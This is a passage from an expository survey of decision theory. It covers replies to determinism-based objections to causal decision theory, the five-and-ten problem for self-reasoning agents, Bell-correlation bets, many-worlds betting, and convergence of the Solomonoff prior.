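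Others have said that these cases are not real decisions, so CDT need not give advice about them. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that someone who faces an infallible predictor cannot consistently think that more than one act is open. Sandgren and Williamson observe that the same argument would apply to every choice in a deterministic world, including whether to carry an umbrella. James Joyce makes a more limited claim. He holds that Suzie faces no real decision when the states in her decision table already settle what she does, but that she can usually describe her choices with states that do not, such as "rain" and "no rain".

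Sandgren and Williamson test this with a choice between three acts in which each possible state rules out just one of them.

| | State that rules out A | State that rules out B | State that rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts remain possible in every state, so this looks like a real decision. A can pay 100 only in the state that rules A out, so anyone who chooses A gets nothing, while anyone who chooses B or C gets 10. Yet if the three states are equally probable, A's expected value under CDT is about 33, and B and C each have an expected value of about 7. If we said that there was no decision here, we could not give the agent the obviously good advice not to choose A.

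### Holding the laws fixed without changing the past

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways for CDT to get the bet on the laws right. One is to allow impossible worlds in the account of counterfactuals. An impossible world is a description that contains a contradiction, for example that L is true, the past is exactly as it was, and Suzie does what L and that past rule out. If L is true, it stays true in the impossible world where she denies it, so her denial would be wrong. Affirming L then scores 0.9 and denying it 0.1.

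The other way is to read the bet as being about our world. Scientists who argue about L want to know whether our world obeys it, not whether it holds in some other world where they act differently. If our world obeys L, that remains true of our world even when Suzie imagines a different act that would have required a miracle. This reading again gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

Both proposals have drawbacks. Schwarz considered something like impossible worlds in 2014 and was uneasy about assigning a value to a contradictory outcome. The other proposal depends on how one reads the bet, and someone could insist that the bet is about L in the ordinary sense. Williamson and Sandgren reply that such a bet would not present a coherent decision. This is close to the reply they reject from Sobel and Joyce, although they apply it to a much stranger bet.

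These repairs also make other problems worse. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $100 if you do not actually take it and costs $10 if you do. If you think there is only a 10 per cent chance you will take it, taking it has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = $89 under CDT, although nobody could win the bet. Williamson and Sandgren accept that this is a counterexample to standard CDT.

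They answer with selective causal decision theory, the rule from their 2020 paper. Before calculating the value of an act, the agent excludes every state in which it knows that the act would break the laws, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1. In the bet on the past, raising then has a value of 1 and lowering a value of 10, so Suzie lowers her hand. In the case with three acts, A has a value of 0 and the others have a value of 10. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent knows of no combination of act and state that would break the laws, so it excludes nothing and takes both boxes. Of the claims in Elga's proof, they reject the one that Suzie should raise her hand in the bet on the past.

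The rule gives good advice in all these cases, but its advice depends heavily on what counts as knowing. If Suzie must be certain before she crosses out a state, she should lower her hand when she is certain of L and raise it when she is 99.99 per cent sure. A threshold of 99 per cent only moves this jump in the advice. Sandgren and Williamson discuss certainty, a threshold and knowledge as possible standards, and leave the choice open.

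### A mixture of the two theories

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* avoids the sudden jump by combining CDT and EDT. Roughly, the agent uses EDT to evaluate each act on the assumption that facts the agent cannot affect determine what it does, and CDT to evaluate each act on the opposite assumption. The final value is an average of the two results, with weights that depend on how likely the agent thinks the first assumption is.

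In the bet on the past, the value of Suzie lowering her hand is 9 higher than that of raising it under EDT, and 1 lower under CDT. If the EDT result gets weight w for both acts and the CDT result gets 1 − w, the value of lowering exceeds that of raising by 9w − (1 − w) = 10w − 1. Suzie should therefore lower her hand if w is more than 0.1. A small change in her confidence in determinism changes the values only slightly.

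Kment starts from the principle that if Suzie is certain of something her decision does not affect, she should remain certain of it whichever act she supposes. She is certain that, given the laws, lowering goes with a lowering past and raising with a raising past. Her decision does not affect this connection, so she should hold it fixed. Lewis's account instead introduces a miracle, which breaks the connection.

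Kment gives a counterexample to the idea that a causal theorist could avoid these problems by dropping counterfactuals and asking directly what each act would cause. You and Mary each have a button, and the first press of either button will improve the world tomorrow. You are certain that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but the world will improve just as much if you don't. Unless you care about who causes the improvement, you have no reason to press, yet you should press according to a theory that counts only what your act causes.

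Kment's view is hard for a committed two-boxer to accept, because it agrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem but not others. On this view, which decision theory a person should follow depends on whether they believe the laws of nature are deterministic. Someone who is certain that the past and the laws determine every act should always use EDT, and so should take one box when the predictor is reliable.

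### Context

McNamara argues in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that the counterfactuals in causal decision theory depend on context, like those in a well-known example from Quine. One person says that if Caesar had fought in Korea he would have used nuclear weapons, and another says that he would have used catapults. Either claim can be right, depending on whether the conversation is about modern weapons or Caesar's own. In McNamara's view, a decision raises certain questions, and the agent should hold fixed any answers that its act does not causally affect.

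In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains, and holding the answer fixed leads to taking both boxes. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, and holding the answer fixed leads to affirming L. So far, these are the results a causal theorist wants.

The bet on the past involves two questions, whether the past was a lowering past and whether L is true. Suzie cannot hold both answers fixed and still consider both acts. McNamara concludes that she should hold neither fixed. Every way of judging which worlds are most similar is then admissible. In his theory, averaging over all these ways gives the same values as EDT, so Suzie lowers her hand.

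This is one way to develop an option Elga had mentioned, which is to use different methods of supposition in different decisions. Elga worried about how to specify which method goes with which decision. McNamara's answer relies on judging which questions a decision raises, and that is not always easy. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem calculates the agent's choice from the laws and the past, then whether it has the right laws would also seem to be a relevant question, and the case would start to look like the bet on the past. But many two-boxers would not expect the predictor's method to matter.

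### Beliefs that change during deliberation

Elga's proof assumes that Suzie has the same probabilities in both cases. Fusco replies in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that Suzie may start with the same probabilities, but that they can change before she acts, because the prizes affect what she is likely to do, and what she is likely to do is evidence about the past.

Fusco illustrates this with a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the resident to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the resident to go. Suppose the resident is initially 75 per cent confident of staying. Under CDT, staying scores 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going scores 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. But as the bus gets closer to Secaucus, the resident becomes more confident that the money is there, and once the probability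 of going passes 40 per cent, going has the higher score. Either choice will look right to someone who has nearly made it, and Fusco's theory permits both.

In the same way, Suzie could become confident that she will affirm L in one case and that she will raise her hand in the other. She would then act on different probabilities in the two cases, and Elga's inequalities would not contradict each other.

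This removes the formal contradiction but leaves open what Suzie should hold fixed when she supposes an act. Suppose that she is now almost certain that she will affirm L, and is still 90 per cent confident that it is true. She must then be about 90 per cent confident, or more, of a lowering past. If she holds the past fixed when she supposes that she denies L, the probability of a lowering past stays the same. But a lowering past and a denial are compatible only if L is false, so denying L still scores about 0.9 or more, and affirming it has no clear advantage. If she holds the laws fixed instead, she will affirm L, but by the same method she should lower her hand in the bet on the past. A change in her beliefs can explain why she chooses differently in the two cases only if she also supposes acts differently in each.

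### Where evidential theory has trouble

EDT gives the answers most people want in both of Ahmed's bets, but it has trouble with a combination of the two. In an example from *Decision-making under determinism*, Suzie has strong evidence both for L and for a lowering past. Lowering her hand affirms that both are true, and raising it denies this. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident that both are true, with the remaining 5 per cent divided equally between lowering and raising. Given that she raises her hand, they cannot both be true, so her denial is certain to be correct. Given that she lowers it, her affirmation is correct with probability 0.95/0.975, or about 0.974. Under EDT, she should therefore deny a claim she is 95 per cent confident is true. A defender can say that anyone who does this will be right. CDT has no advantage here, because denial gets the same perfect score under every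 theory covered by Elga's proof.

In this example Suzie thinks there is only a 2.5 per cent chance that she will raise her hand. If she became certain of L and of the lowering past, that chance would fall to zero. The value EDT gives to raising would then be undefined, because calculating P(s ∣ a) means dividing by P(a), and when P(a) is zero the result is 0/0. An agent that knows what it will do cannot use the formula to compare that act with any other. The problem doesn't require determinism, but in a deterministic world an agent could in principle work out its own act from the laws and the past.

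A very small probability can be almost as bad as a probability of zero. Suppose a machine can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It assigns a probability of 0.001 to taking the $10, because it believes it would do so only through a fault that would also destroy the money. Given that it takes the $10, it expects to get nothing. Under EDT, it therefore takes the $5, which confirms its belief about itself, and it never finds out that it could have had $10.

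### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe a version of this for an agent that reasons by proof. The agent is a program that has access to its own code and the rules of the situation: it gets $5 if it takes the $5 bill and $10 if it takes the $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The program can still end up taking the $5.

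In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5. The second half of S would then be true because the agent would not take the $10, and the first half is true by the rules of the problem. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if S has a proof, S is true. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a sufficiently strong logical system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So S has a proof, and if the agent searches for long enough to find it, it takes the $5 without having made a logical error or proved anything false.

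The usual fixes keep the agent uncertain about what it will do. One is to make it occasionally choose at random. If the machine with the fault tosses a coin between the bills 1 per cent of the time, it takes the $10 because of the coin with a probability of 0.005, compared with 0.001 because of the fault. Its expected gain from taking the $10 is then $10 × 0.005/0.006, or about $8.33, so EDT recommends taking it. However, the agent sometimes chooses the worse bill, and it learns only what happens when it takes the $10 at random. If a predictor left a bonus for agents that take the $10 as a matter of policy, the agent would not discover it by choosing at random.

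One repair for the agent that uses proofs is called playing chicken with the universe. If the agent ever proves that it will not perform some act, it performs that act immediately. A proof of S would let the agent prove that it will not take the $10, and the new rule would then make it take the $10. The argument that S is true if it has a proof therefore fails. The repair helps only if the agent's reasoning is sound, since a faulty proof that it will not perform some disastrous act would make it perform that act.

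A third approach is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, rather than defining them by division. Functions that do this, called Popper functions, can give a value to P(s ∣ a) even when P(a) is zero. Williamson and Sandgren suggest using them in a version of CDT based on objective chances, for acts that have no chance of happening. The formula then always has a value, but the value may not be sensible. An agent could assign probability 1 to getting nothing if it takes the $10, and as long as it never takes the $10, no experience will contradict this.

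CDT's formula uses P(s), which does not involve dividing by the probability of an act, so CDT avoids the problem if the states leave every act possible. But Brian Hedden, whom McNamara quotes, points out that in Lewis's version a state may include anything that the agent's act does not cause. In a deterministic world this can include the whole past and the laws, which together allow only one act, so the other acts have no defined value. The causal theorist therefore has to leave something out of the states, and the replies to Ahmed differ on what to leave out.

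## Quantum correlations and branching worlds

Ahmed's argument from determinism relies on bets about the state of the world 10,000 years ago, which no one could settle because nobody can inspect that state. Experimenters can settle bets on quantum measurements in a laboratory. These bets involve pairs of entangled particles, which quantum theory can describe fully only as a pair. Measurements on the two particles agree more often than they could if each particle carried its own instructions from the start.

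### The CHSH game

In the CHSH game, two players, Alice and Charlie, sit too far apart to exchange a signal during a round. A referee tosses a coin for each player to decide whether to ask them "red" or "green", and each player answers +1 or −1. They win if their answers match, except when both are asked "green", when they win if their answers differ. The game is named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who published the inequality behind it in 1969.

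The players may agree on a plan beforehand. To win on the first three pairs of questions, Alice's red answer must equal both of Charlie's answers, and her green answer must equal his red answer. All four answers are then equal, so the players lose when both hear "green". Any fixed plan therefore fails for at least one of the four equally likely pairs, so it wins at most 75 per cent of rounds. Choosing between plans at random does not help, because the average of several win rates cannot exceed the best of them.

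Entangled photons allow a higher score. Each player sends a photon at a polarizing filter and answers +1 if it passes through and −1 if it does not. For a suitable entangled pair, the probability that the answers match is cos² θ, where θ is the angle between the two filters. Alice sets her filter to 0° for red and 45° for green. Charlie uses 22.5° for red and −22.5° for green.

| Alice's question, Charlie's question | Answers needed | Angle between filters | Chance of a match | Chance of winning |
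|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | Same | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Red, green | Same | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Green, red | Same | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Green, green | Different | 67.5° | 14.6% | 85.4% |

The players still cannot send each other messages this way, since each of them sees +1 half the time whatever the other does.

In 1964 John Bell had proved that a whole class of theories cannot reproduce such results. Let λ stand for everything in the particles' shared past that could affect the answers. A local hidden-variable theory makes two assumptions. The probability of λ does not depend on which questions the players get, and once λ and a player's own question are given, that player's answer does not depend on anything that happens on the other side. If x and y are the questions and a and b the answers, it follows that

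P(a, b ∣ x, y) = Σ_λ P(λ) × P(a ∣ x, λ) × P(b ∣ y, λ)

This formula describes a random choice between plans, so it cannot yield more than 75 per cent. Experiments have exceeded that limit many times, which means at least one of the assumptions is false in our world.

### Cavalcanti's argument

In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti (2009) argues that causal decision theory (CDT) makes the same two assumptions as Bell's theorem. Lewis's version of CDT weights each causal hypothesis K by its unconditional probability P(K), even if the act is evidence about K. This corresponds to the assumption that λ is independent of the questions. CDT also needs K to be detailed enough that, given K, events outside the agent's influence do not vary with the act. Otherwise it could not recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This corresponds to the assumption that, given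 λ, the result on one side does not depend on the question or result on the other. For two agents who cannot influence each other's results, CDT's formula becomes Bell's formula with K in place of λ.

Cavalcanti turns this into a game show. Alice has a long row of sealed boxes in Amsterdam, and each has a partner in Brisbane, where Charlie is. Pressing a red or green button on a box releases a marble marked +1 or −1. Afterwards the host calculates

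F = E(red, red) + E(red, green) + E(green, red) − E(green, green)

where each E is the average product of the two marks for that pair of buttons. F is another way to express the win rate in the CHSH game: 75 per cent corresponds to F = 2, and 85.4 per cent to F = 2√2, or about 2.83. Alice can take $1,000 and leave, or play for $1,000,000, which she wins if F is above 2.8. Almost everyone who plays wins.

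The host explains that the marks were on the marbles all along, and that the mechanism predicted which buttons the players would press. If Alice follows CDT, she reasons that she cannot change the marks, so she averages over them without regard to her own choice. That gives an F of at most 2, and she leaves with $1,000.

This is still a Newcomb problem with an imaginary predictor. But entangled particles produce the same values of F, and how they do so is disputed. Cavalcanti considers four causal hypotheses, all of which fit the data.

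| Hypothesis | Explanation of the correlations | Largest F under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlation | They have no cause | 2 |
| Nonlocal causation | An influence travels faster than light | 2.83 |
| Superdeterminism | A common cause fixes both the players' choices and the results | 2 |
| Retrocausality | The players' choices affect the particles' earlier state | 2.83 |

Suppose Alice assigns total credence ε to the hypotheses that limit F to 2. Her expected F is then at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε), which is less than the value experiments produce. The experiments cannot reduce ε, because all four hypotheses predict the same results. Cavalcanti concludes that for any ε above zero, the host can set a threshold that makes Alice refuse a game she would almost certainly win.

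That last step does not work with the prizes in the story. The same causal hypothesis presumably applies to every pair of particles, so with ε = 0.01 Alice should think there is a 99 per cent chance that F will be about 2.83, and she should play for the million. To exploit her, the host has to change the stakes. If she would win $1 for an F above 2.8 and lose $1,000 otherwise, the bet's expected value under CDT is 0.99 − 10 = −$9.01, so she would turn it down every time, although everyone who accepts it wins. The general conclusion therefore still holds, but a smaller ε requires more lopsided stakes.

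### Ahmed and Caulton's version

*Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (Ahmed and Caulton, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion but rejects Cavalcanti's argument. Ahmed and Caulton think Cavalcanti's calculation treats Charlie's choice as an act, when from Alice's point of view it is part of the state of the world. They use a different experiment, with one agent and two devices. Each device has settings 1, 2 and 3 and displays "yes" or "no". The devices always agree when they are at the same setting, and agree 25 per cent of the time when their settings differ.

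Instructions carried by the particles could not produce these figures. Both particles would need the same instructions, for example "yes at 1 and 2, no at 3". With two possible answers for three settings, at least two settings must share an answer. So the devices would agree for at least one of the three pairs of different settings, or at least a third of the time when averaged over those pairs.

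Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, discusses a bet, taken from Ahmed's book, that uses this gap. The agent chooses two different settings and then bets on the readings. A correct bet on "same" pays $2 and a correct bet on "different" pays $1. Under the quantum probabilities, the expected value of betting on "same" is 0.25 × $2 = $0.50, and the expected value of betting on "different" is 0.75 × $1 = $0.75.

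Ahmed argues that CDT can favour "same". He says CDT should treat the chances of the readings as independent if the readings do not affect each other. Let p and q be the chances of "yes" on the two devices when both are at the same setting. The devices are certain to agree, so pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1, and p and q must be both 0 or both 1. The chances therefore amount to a set of instructions, and the devices should agree at least a third of the time. If the agent regards the three pairs of settings as equivalent, "same" is worth at least $0.67 and "different" at most $0.67.

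According to Ahmed and Caulton, CDT has this problem under three of eight possible explanations of the experiment. Each of the three leaves a correlation without a causal explanation, either between the settings and the particles' earlier state, between the two readings, or between a reading and the distant setting. They extend the argument to anyone who gives any credence to one of these explanations.

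### Which correlations a causal agent may use

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reply that these are not Newcomb problems. They argue that choosing a bet does not affect the readings or provide evidence about them, whereas choosing boxes in Newcomb's problem provides evidence about what the boxes contain. EDT and CDT should therefore both use the chances that quantum theory gives. On their account, CDT requires the agent's confidence in "if I did A, S would happen" to equal the chance of S given A. They treat causation as a stand-in for physical dependence, which may include lawlike correlations that nobody can explain causally.

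The two sides disagree about the premise that CDT must give causally independent events independent chances. Ahmed and Caulton accept it because they think a chance should measure causal influence in the particular case. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) also ascribes a strong independence assumption to CDT, namely that a decision affects nothing outside its future light cone (the region a signal from it could reach). Koberinski and colleagues reply that Bell experiments give us reason to reject Ahmed and Caulton's premise. Someone who accepted that premise would bet against the evidence under EDT as well.

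Schwarz gives a simple counterexample to measuring chance by causal influence. Suppose both devices were at setting 3 and the run is over, but you have not seen the result. You are offered a bet that the readings match. Buying the bet has no influence on the readings, but it would be absurd to put the chance of a match at one half, because they are certain to match.

I think the reply succeeds for correlations between the two readings.

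A two-boxer must assume that the state of the world does not depend on the act, but need not assume that two results of the act are independent of each other. Superdeterminism is harder to dismiss, because if a common cause links the settings to the particles' hidden state, an agent's choice of setting is evidence about something the agent cannot influence, as in Newcomb's problem. Koberinski and colleagues object that the Kochen–Specker theorem rules out the hidden variables that Ahmed and Caulton use here. But the theorem assumes that the hidden state determines results even for measurements that nobody makes, and a superdeterministic theory only has to give the right results for the measurements that are made.

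A causal theorist can give superdeterminism no credence, or can accept the losses as a two-boxer does. Cavalcanti points out that accepting them has a strange consequence, because the odds at which people took such bets would reveal their opinions about causal hypotheses that no experiment can tell apart.

### Why causal graphs need fine-tuning

Many versions of CDT represent the world with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent deletes the arrows into it, sets it to the chosen value and works out what follows. The graph also restricts the probabilities. Given its direct causes, a variable must be independent of everything except its own effects.

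Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, ask which causal graphs could explain a Bell experiment. They exclude graphs that need fine-tuning, where the arrows would normally make two variables correlated but the numerical values happen to cancel the correlation. Suppose A and B are independent coin tosses, and C is 1 only if both land heads. The natural graph has arrows from A and B to C. A graph with arrows from C to A and B and from B to A can produce the same statistics, but only if B lands heads exactly a third of the time when C is 0. If that figure changes to a half, the two tosses are no longer independent.

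In the experiment, the two settings are independent of each other, and each reading is independent of the distant setting once its own setting is given. Without fine-tuning, no arrow or hidden common cause can connect a setting to the distant reading, because that connection would make them correlated. One reading cannot affect the other, because it would pass on the influence of its own setting. The only possible link between the two sides is therefore a common cause of the readings. Bell's formula then applies, and the graph cannot reproduce the observed correlations.

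Faster-than-light influences, superdeterminism and retrocausality without causal loops therefore all require fine-tuning. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, for instance, a measurement on one side affects the other, but the particles' unknown positions have exactly the distribution that hides the effect.

An agent with a fine-tuned causal graph can still bet well. If the graph includes a faster-than-light arrow with the right values, CDT will use the correct probabilities. But such a graph is difficult to learn. Wood and Spekkens show that a standard algorithm, which uses only information about which variables are independent, selects the local graph. An agent that relied on this algorithm would expect to win at most 75 per cent of rounds in the CHSH game.

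In *Spurious quantum correlations*, Khanna, Pusey and Colbeck (2026) found arrangements whose correlations look quantum in one causal graph but have a classical explanation without fine-tuning in another. No such alternative exists for Bell's arrangement.

### Quantum causal models

Another response keeps the local graph and changes the rule that connects it to probabilities. *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (Allen, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) starts from a two-part principle due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. First, correlated events must have a causal explanation. Second, if a common cause is the whole explanation, the events must be independent given that cause. The CHSH results conflict with the second part.

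Allen and colleagues replace it with a condition on quantum systems. System A is the complete common cause of B and C if the process from A to B and C can be described as reversible, with two extra inputs, one able to influence only B and the other only C. The ordinary principle is a special case. The particles' common source can then explain their correlation without faster-than-light influences or fine-tuning. An agent that used CDT with such a model would calculate the joint probability of the readings for each choice of settings and expect to win 85 per cent of rounds.

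In ordinary causal models, if B would have been different had A been different, then A is a cause of B. Versions of CDT tend to treat the two claims as equivalent, but *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (Suresh, Frembs and Cavalcanti 2023) shows that in quantum models the counterfactual can be true even when A is not a cause of B. The paper also distinguishes supposing that someone intervened to change an event from supposing only that it turned out differently. Some counterfactuals in these models have no definite truth value. A causal theorist who uses quantum models therefore has to say whether the theory is about causes or counterfactuals, and which kind of counterfactual it needs.

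Another problem is that leading versions of these models distinguish settings that an agent controls from outcomes that it does not, or observed events from unobserved ones, as Cavalcanti (2016) notes in *Bell's theorem and the measurement problem*. This is awkward for a fundamental theory of physics. It matters less to decision theory, which starts with an agent and its acts, but it means that these models do not explain in physical terms what makes something an agent's choice.

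### Betting when every outcome occurs

In the discussion so far, each measurement has had one result. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that every possible result occurs. On this many-worlds view, the measuring device and the observer divide into versions that see different results, in separate branches that no longer affect each other noticeably. Each branch has a weight, and the weights add up to one. Under the Born rule of standard quantum theory, a result's weight is its probability.

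An agent who believes in many worlds has no obvious use for that probability, because it expects every result to occur and so seems to have nothing to be uncertain about. But it still needs to know whether $100 in a branch of weight 0.9 is better than $100 in a branch of weight 0.1. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that rational preferences alone answer this question. The philosopher David Wallace developed the argument into a formal theorem and presented a full version in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012).

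The theorem assumes that the agent knows the quantum state and has a wide range of acts available. It can arrange any reward in any branch, make further measurements, and erase every trace of how a reward came about. Its preferences must also meet several conditions:

- It ranks the available acts consistently, and very small changes to the acts do not reverse a strict preference.
- If all its future versions would prefer one continuation to another, it prefers that continuation now.
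- It cares only about the physical state that an act produces.
- It does not care about branching in itself, if the reward is the same in every new branch.

Wallace proved that such an agent ranks acts by multiplying the utility in each branch by the branch's weight and adding the results, so it bets as if the Born rule gave the probabilities.

Suppose a photon passes a filter in one branch and is blocked in another of equal weight. One bet pays $100 if the photon passes, and another pays $100 if it is blocked. Once the agent erases the record of what the photon did, either bet leaves $100 in one branch and nothing in another of equal weight. Both bets then result in the same physical state, so the agent must value them equally.

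Now suppose that passing has a weight of 2/3. In the branch where the photon passes, the agent can make another measurement that splits that branch into two of equal weight. There are now three branches of weight 1/3, and a bet on passing pays in two of them. The split changed no one's reward, so the original bet must also be worth the same as a two-thirds chance of $100. The same method works for every fraction, and the continuity condition covers the remaining weights.

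This also explains why the agent should not give every branch equal weight. An agent who did so would value the bet at one half before the extra measurement and two-thirds after it. Wallace adds that there is no definite number of branches, because the number depends on how finely one distinguishes between them.

### Caring about branches differently

Critics ask why it would be irrational to care about branches in some other way. The philosopher Huw Price argued that if all the branches are real, an agent might care about how rewards are distributed among them, much as a parent might not want one child to suffer for another's gain. Other critics suspect that the argument is circular, because physicists identify branches by neglecting effects of very small weight, which seems to assume that small weights matter less.

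The usual reply to Price is that such preferences lead to inconsistent plans. For example, an agent might value a bet at halfway between the bet's average payoff and its payoff in the worst branch. A first measurement creates two equal branches. The agent gets nothing in one, and in the other it can either take $40 or make a second measurement, which pays $100 in one of two equal branches and nothing in the other.

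| When the agent compares the options | Value of taking $40 | Value of the second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first measurement | ½ × $20 + ½ × $0 = $10 | ½ × $25 + ½ × $0 = $12.50 |
| After it, in the lucky branch | ½ × $40 + ½ × $40 = $40 | ½ × $50 + ½ × $0 = $25 |

The agent plans to make the second measurement but takes the $40 when the time comes. In a world that is always branching, the agent would constantly abandon its plans.

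However, the agent abandons its plan only because it stops caring about the version of itself that got nothing. Continuing to care would be odd in a single world, where the unlucky version never existed, but on the many-worlds view that version does exist. The reply therefore needs the further premise that a rational agent ignores branches it can no longer affect, which Price's agent has no obvious reason to accept.

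Defenders also point out that single-world theories raise a similar question. Most people agree that a rational agent should be 90 per cent confident that an event will happen if its objective chance is 90 per cent, but philosophers have no generally accepted proof of this. The Deutsch–Wallace theorem does fairly well by comparison, even if some of its conditions are open to doubt.

### What remains of expected utility theory

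If the theorem's conditions hold, the expected utility formula keeps its form, with branch weights in place of probabilities. Utilities work as they do in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, where the agent already knows the probabilities. The philosopher Hilary Greaves interprets the weights as measuring how much the agent cares about each of its future versions, rather than how likely each result is.

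The agent still needs ordinary probabilities for matters that have nothing to do with branching, such as whether the many-worlds view is true or what state a particle is in. The theorem also relies on acts that would be very hard to perform. Just as Savage's agent had to consider a good omelette made with a rotten egg, Wallace's must be able to erase every trace of a measurement, which is feasible for a few particles but not for a laboratory.

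EDT and CDT still disagree about Newcomb's problem in a branching world, because a predictor can fill the boxes there too. But Ahmed and Caulton concede that their bets on entangled particles do not make the two theories disagree under any version of the many-worlds view.

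## Prediction in a computable world

An agent that knows a particle's quantum state can use the Born rule to get the probabilities of measurement outcomes. Solomonoff proposed his prior as a source of probabilities for an agent that does not know the laws of its world. By the main theorem about this prior, its predictions approach the true probabilities if some program can calculate those probabilities.

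### The convergence theorem

Suppose data arrive one symbol at a time from a probability distribution μ, which the agent does not know. At step t the agent has seen the earlier data, x₍<t₎, and uses the Solomonoff prior M to give a probability to each possible next symbol a. Its error at that step is the sum, over all symbols, of the squared difference between M's probability and μ's. If there are two symbols, and M gives one of them a probability of 70 per cent when its true probability is 90 per cent, the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

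Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates μ. Solomonoff proved that the total expected error has a limit, even if the data never end:

Σₜ E[Σₐ (M(a ∣ x₍<t₎) − μ(a ∣ x₍<t₎))²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

E is the average over the data that μ might produce. The version in *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) adds a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine to the right-hand side.

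Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the limit for a law that takes 100 bits to describe is about 69.3. With two symbols, a forecast that is wrong by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of forecasts with errors at least that large is at most 69.3/0.02, or about 3,470. But there is no general way to tell when these errors will occur, so an agent can't know that it has made the last one.

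The theorem requires only that μ be computable, so the data need not repeat or settle into a stable average.

### Where the proof needs a computable world

The proof, which Hutter gives in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, is easiest to follow when M is a weighted average of hypotheses ν:

M(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

1. One of the terms in this sum belongs to μ. No term is negative, so M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every string x.
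2. Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives ln[μ(x)/M(x)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.
3. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it. The logarithm in step 2 is therefore a sum with one term for each symbol. The expected value of each term under μ is a standard measure of the difference between two forecasts, their relative entropy.
4. Relative entropy is never smaller than the squared error. When the true probability is 90 per cent and the forecast is 70 per cent, for example, it is about 0.116, compared with 0.08. The total squared error therefore has the same limit.

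Only Step 1 needs μ to be computable. If no program can calculate μ, the sum has no term for it, so the inequality has no positive weight to use. The other steps hold for any probability distributions. Hutter's proof works for any countable list of hypotheses that includes μ, with a bound of ln(1/w) if μ has weight w. Computability matters because it determines which hypotheses are on the list, so assuming that μ is computable is a form of realizability.

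If μ is deterministic, the guarantee is even simpler. Suppose the agent always guesses the symbol to which M assigns the highest probability. Whenever it guesses wrong, M assigned the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so M's probability for the whole string falls by at least half. For a 100-bit law, that probability never falls below 2^(−100), so the agent makes at most 100 wrong guesses. An agent that instead tried laws one by one from a list could make 999,999 mistakes before reaching the millionth.

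Good forecasts also lead to good decisions, as long as the decisions do not affect the data. Hutter's example is someone who chooses each day between an umbrella and sunglasses and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the weather. Suppose that μ takes 100 bits to describe, and that a person who knew μ would expect to lose 10,000 in total over many days. Someone who used M instead would expect to lose at most about 1,740 more, or 17 per cent. Once the informed person's expected loss reaches a million, the expected extra loss is at most about 16,700, or less than 2 per cent.

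### Deterministic and random laws

Solomonoff's original formula for M sums over deterministic programs. The theorem still covers random processes, because a large family of deterministic programs can together represent one random hypothesis.

Suppose a 20-bit instruction makes the universal machine copy the rest of its input to its output. To print a string of n bits, the machine has to read those n bits after the instruction. The program for that string therefore adds 2^(−20−n) to the string's prior probability, which equals 2^(−20) × 2^(−n). The second factor is the probability of getting the string by tossing a fair coin n times. Together, the copying programs add a fair coin to the mixture, with a weight of 2^(−20). For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, a different instruction could make the machine read its input as numbers between 0 and 1 and print "heads" whenever the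 number is below 0.9.

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) applies this idea to every program. It splits a program into a first part, which selects a simpler machine, and a second part, which the selected machine reads. Summing over all possible second parts gives the probability that the selected machine prints the data, and the length of the first part gives that machine's weight. Every Solomonoff prior is therefore also a weighted average of probabilistic hypotheses. The paper also proves the converse, that any such average with suitable weights is exactly equal to the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Earlier proofs had shown that the two were equal only up to a constant factor.

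An agent that uses M does not have to decide whether the laws of nature are deterministic, because μ can be the same whether measurement results are random or follow from hidden starting positions that are themselves random. Determinism caused problems for causal decision theory because the agent had to suppose that it performed acts the laws ruled out, whereas prediction does not require the agent to suppose this.

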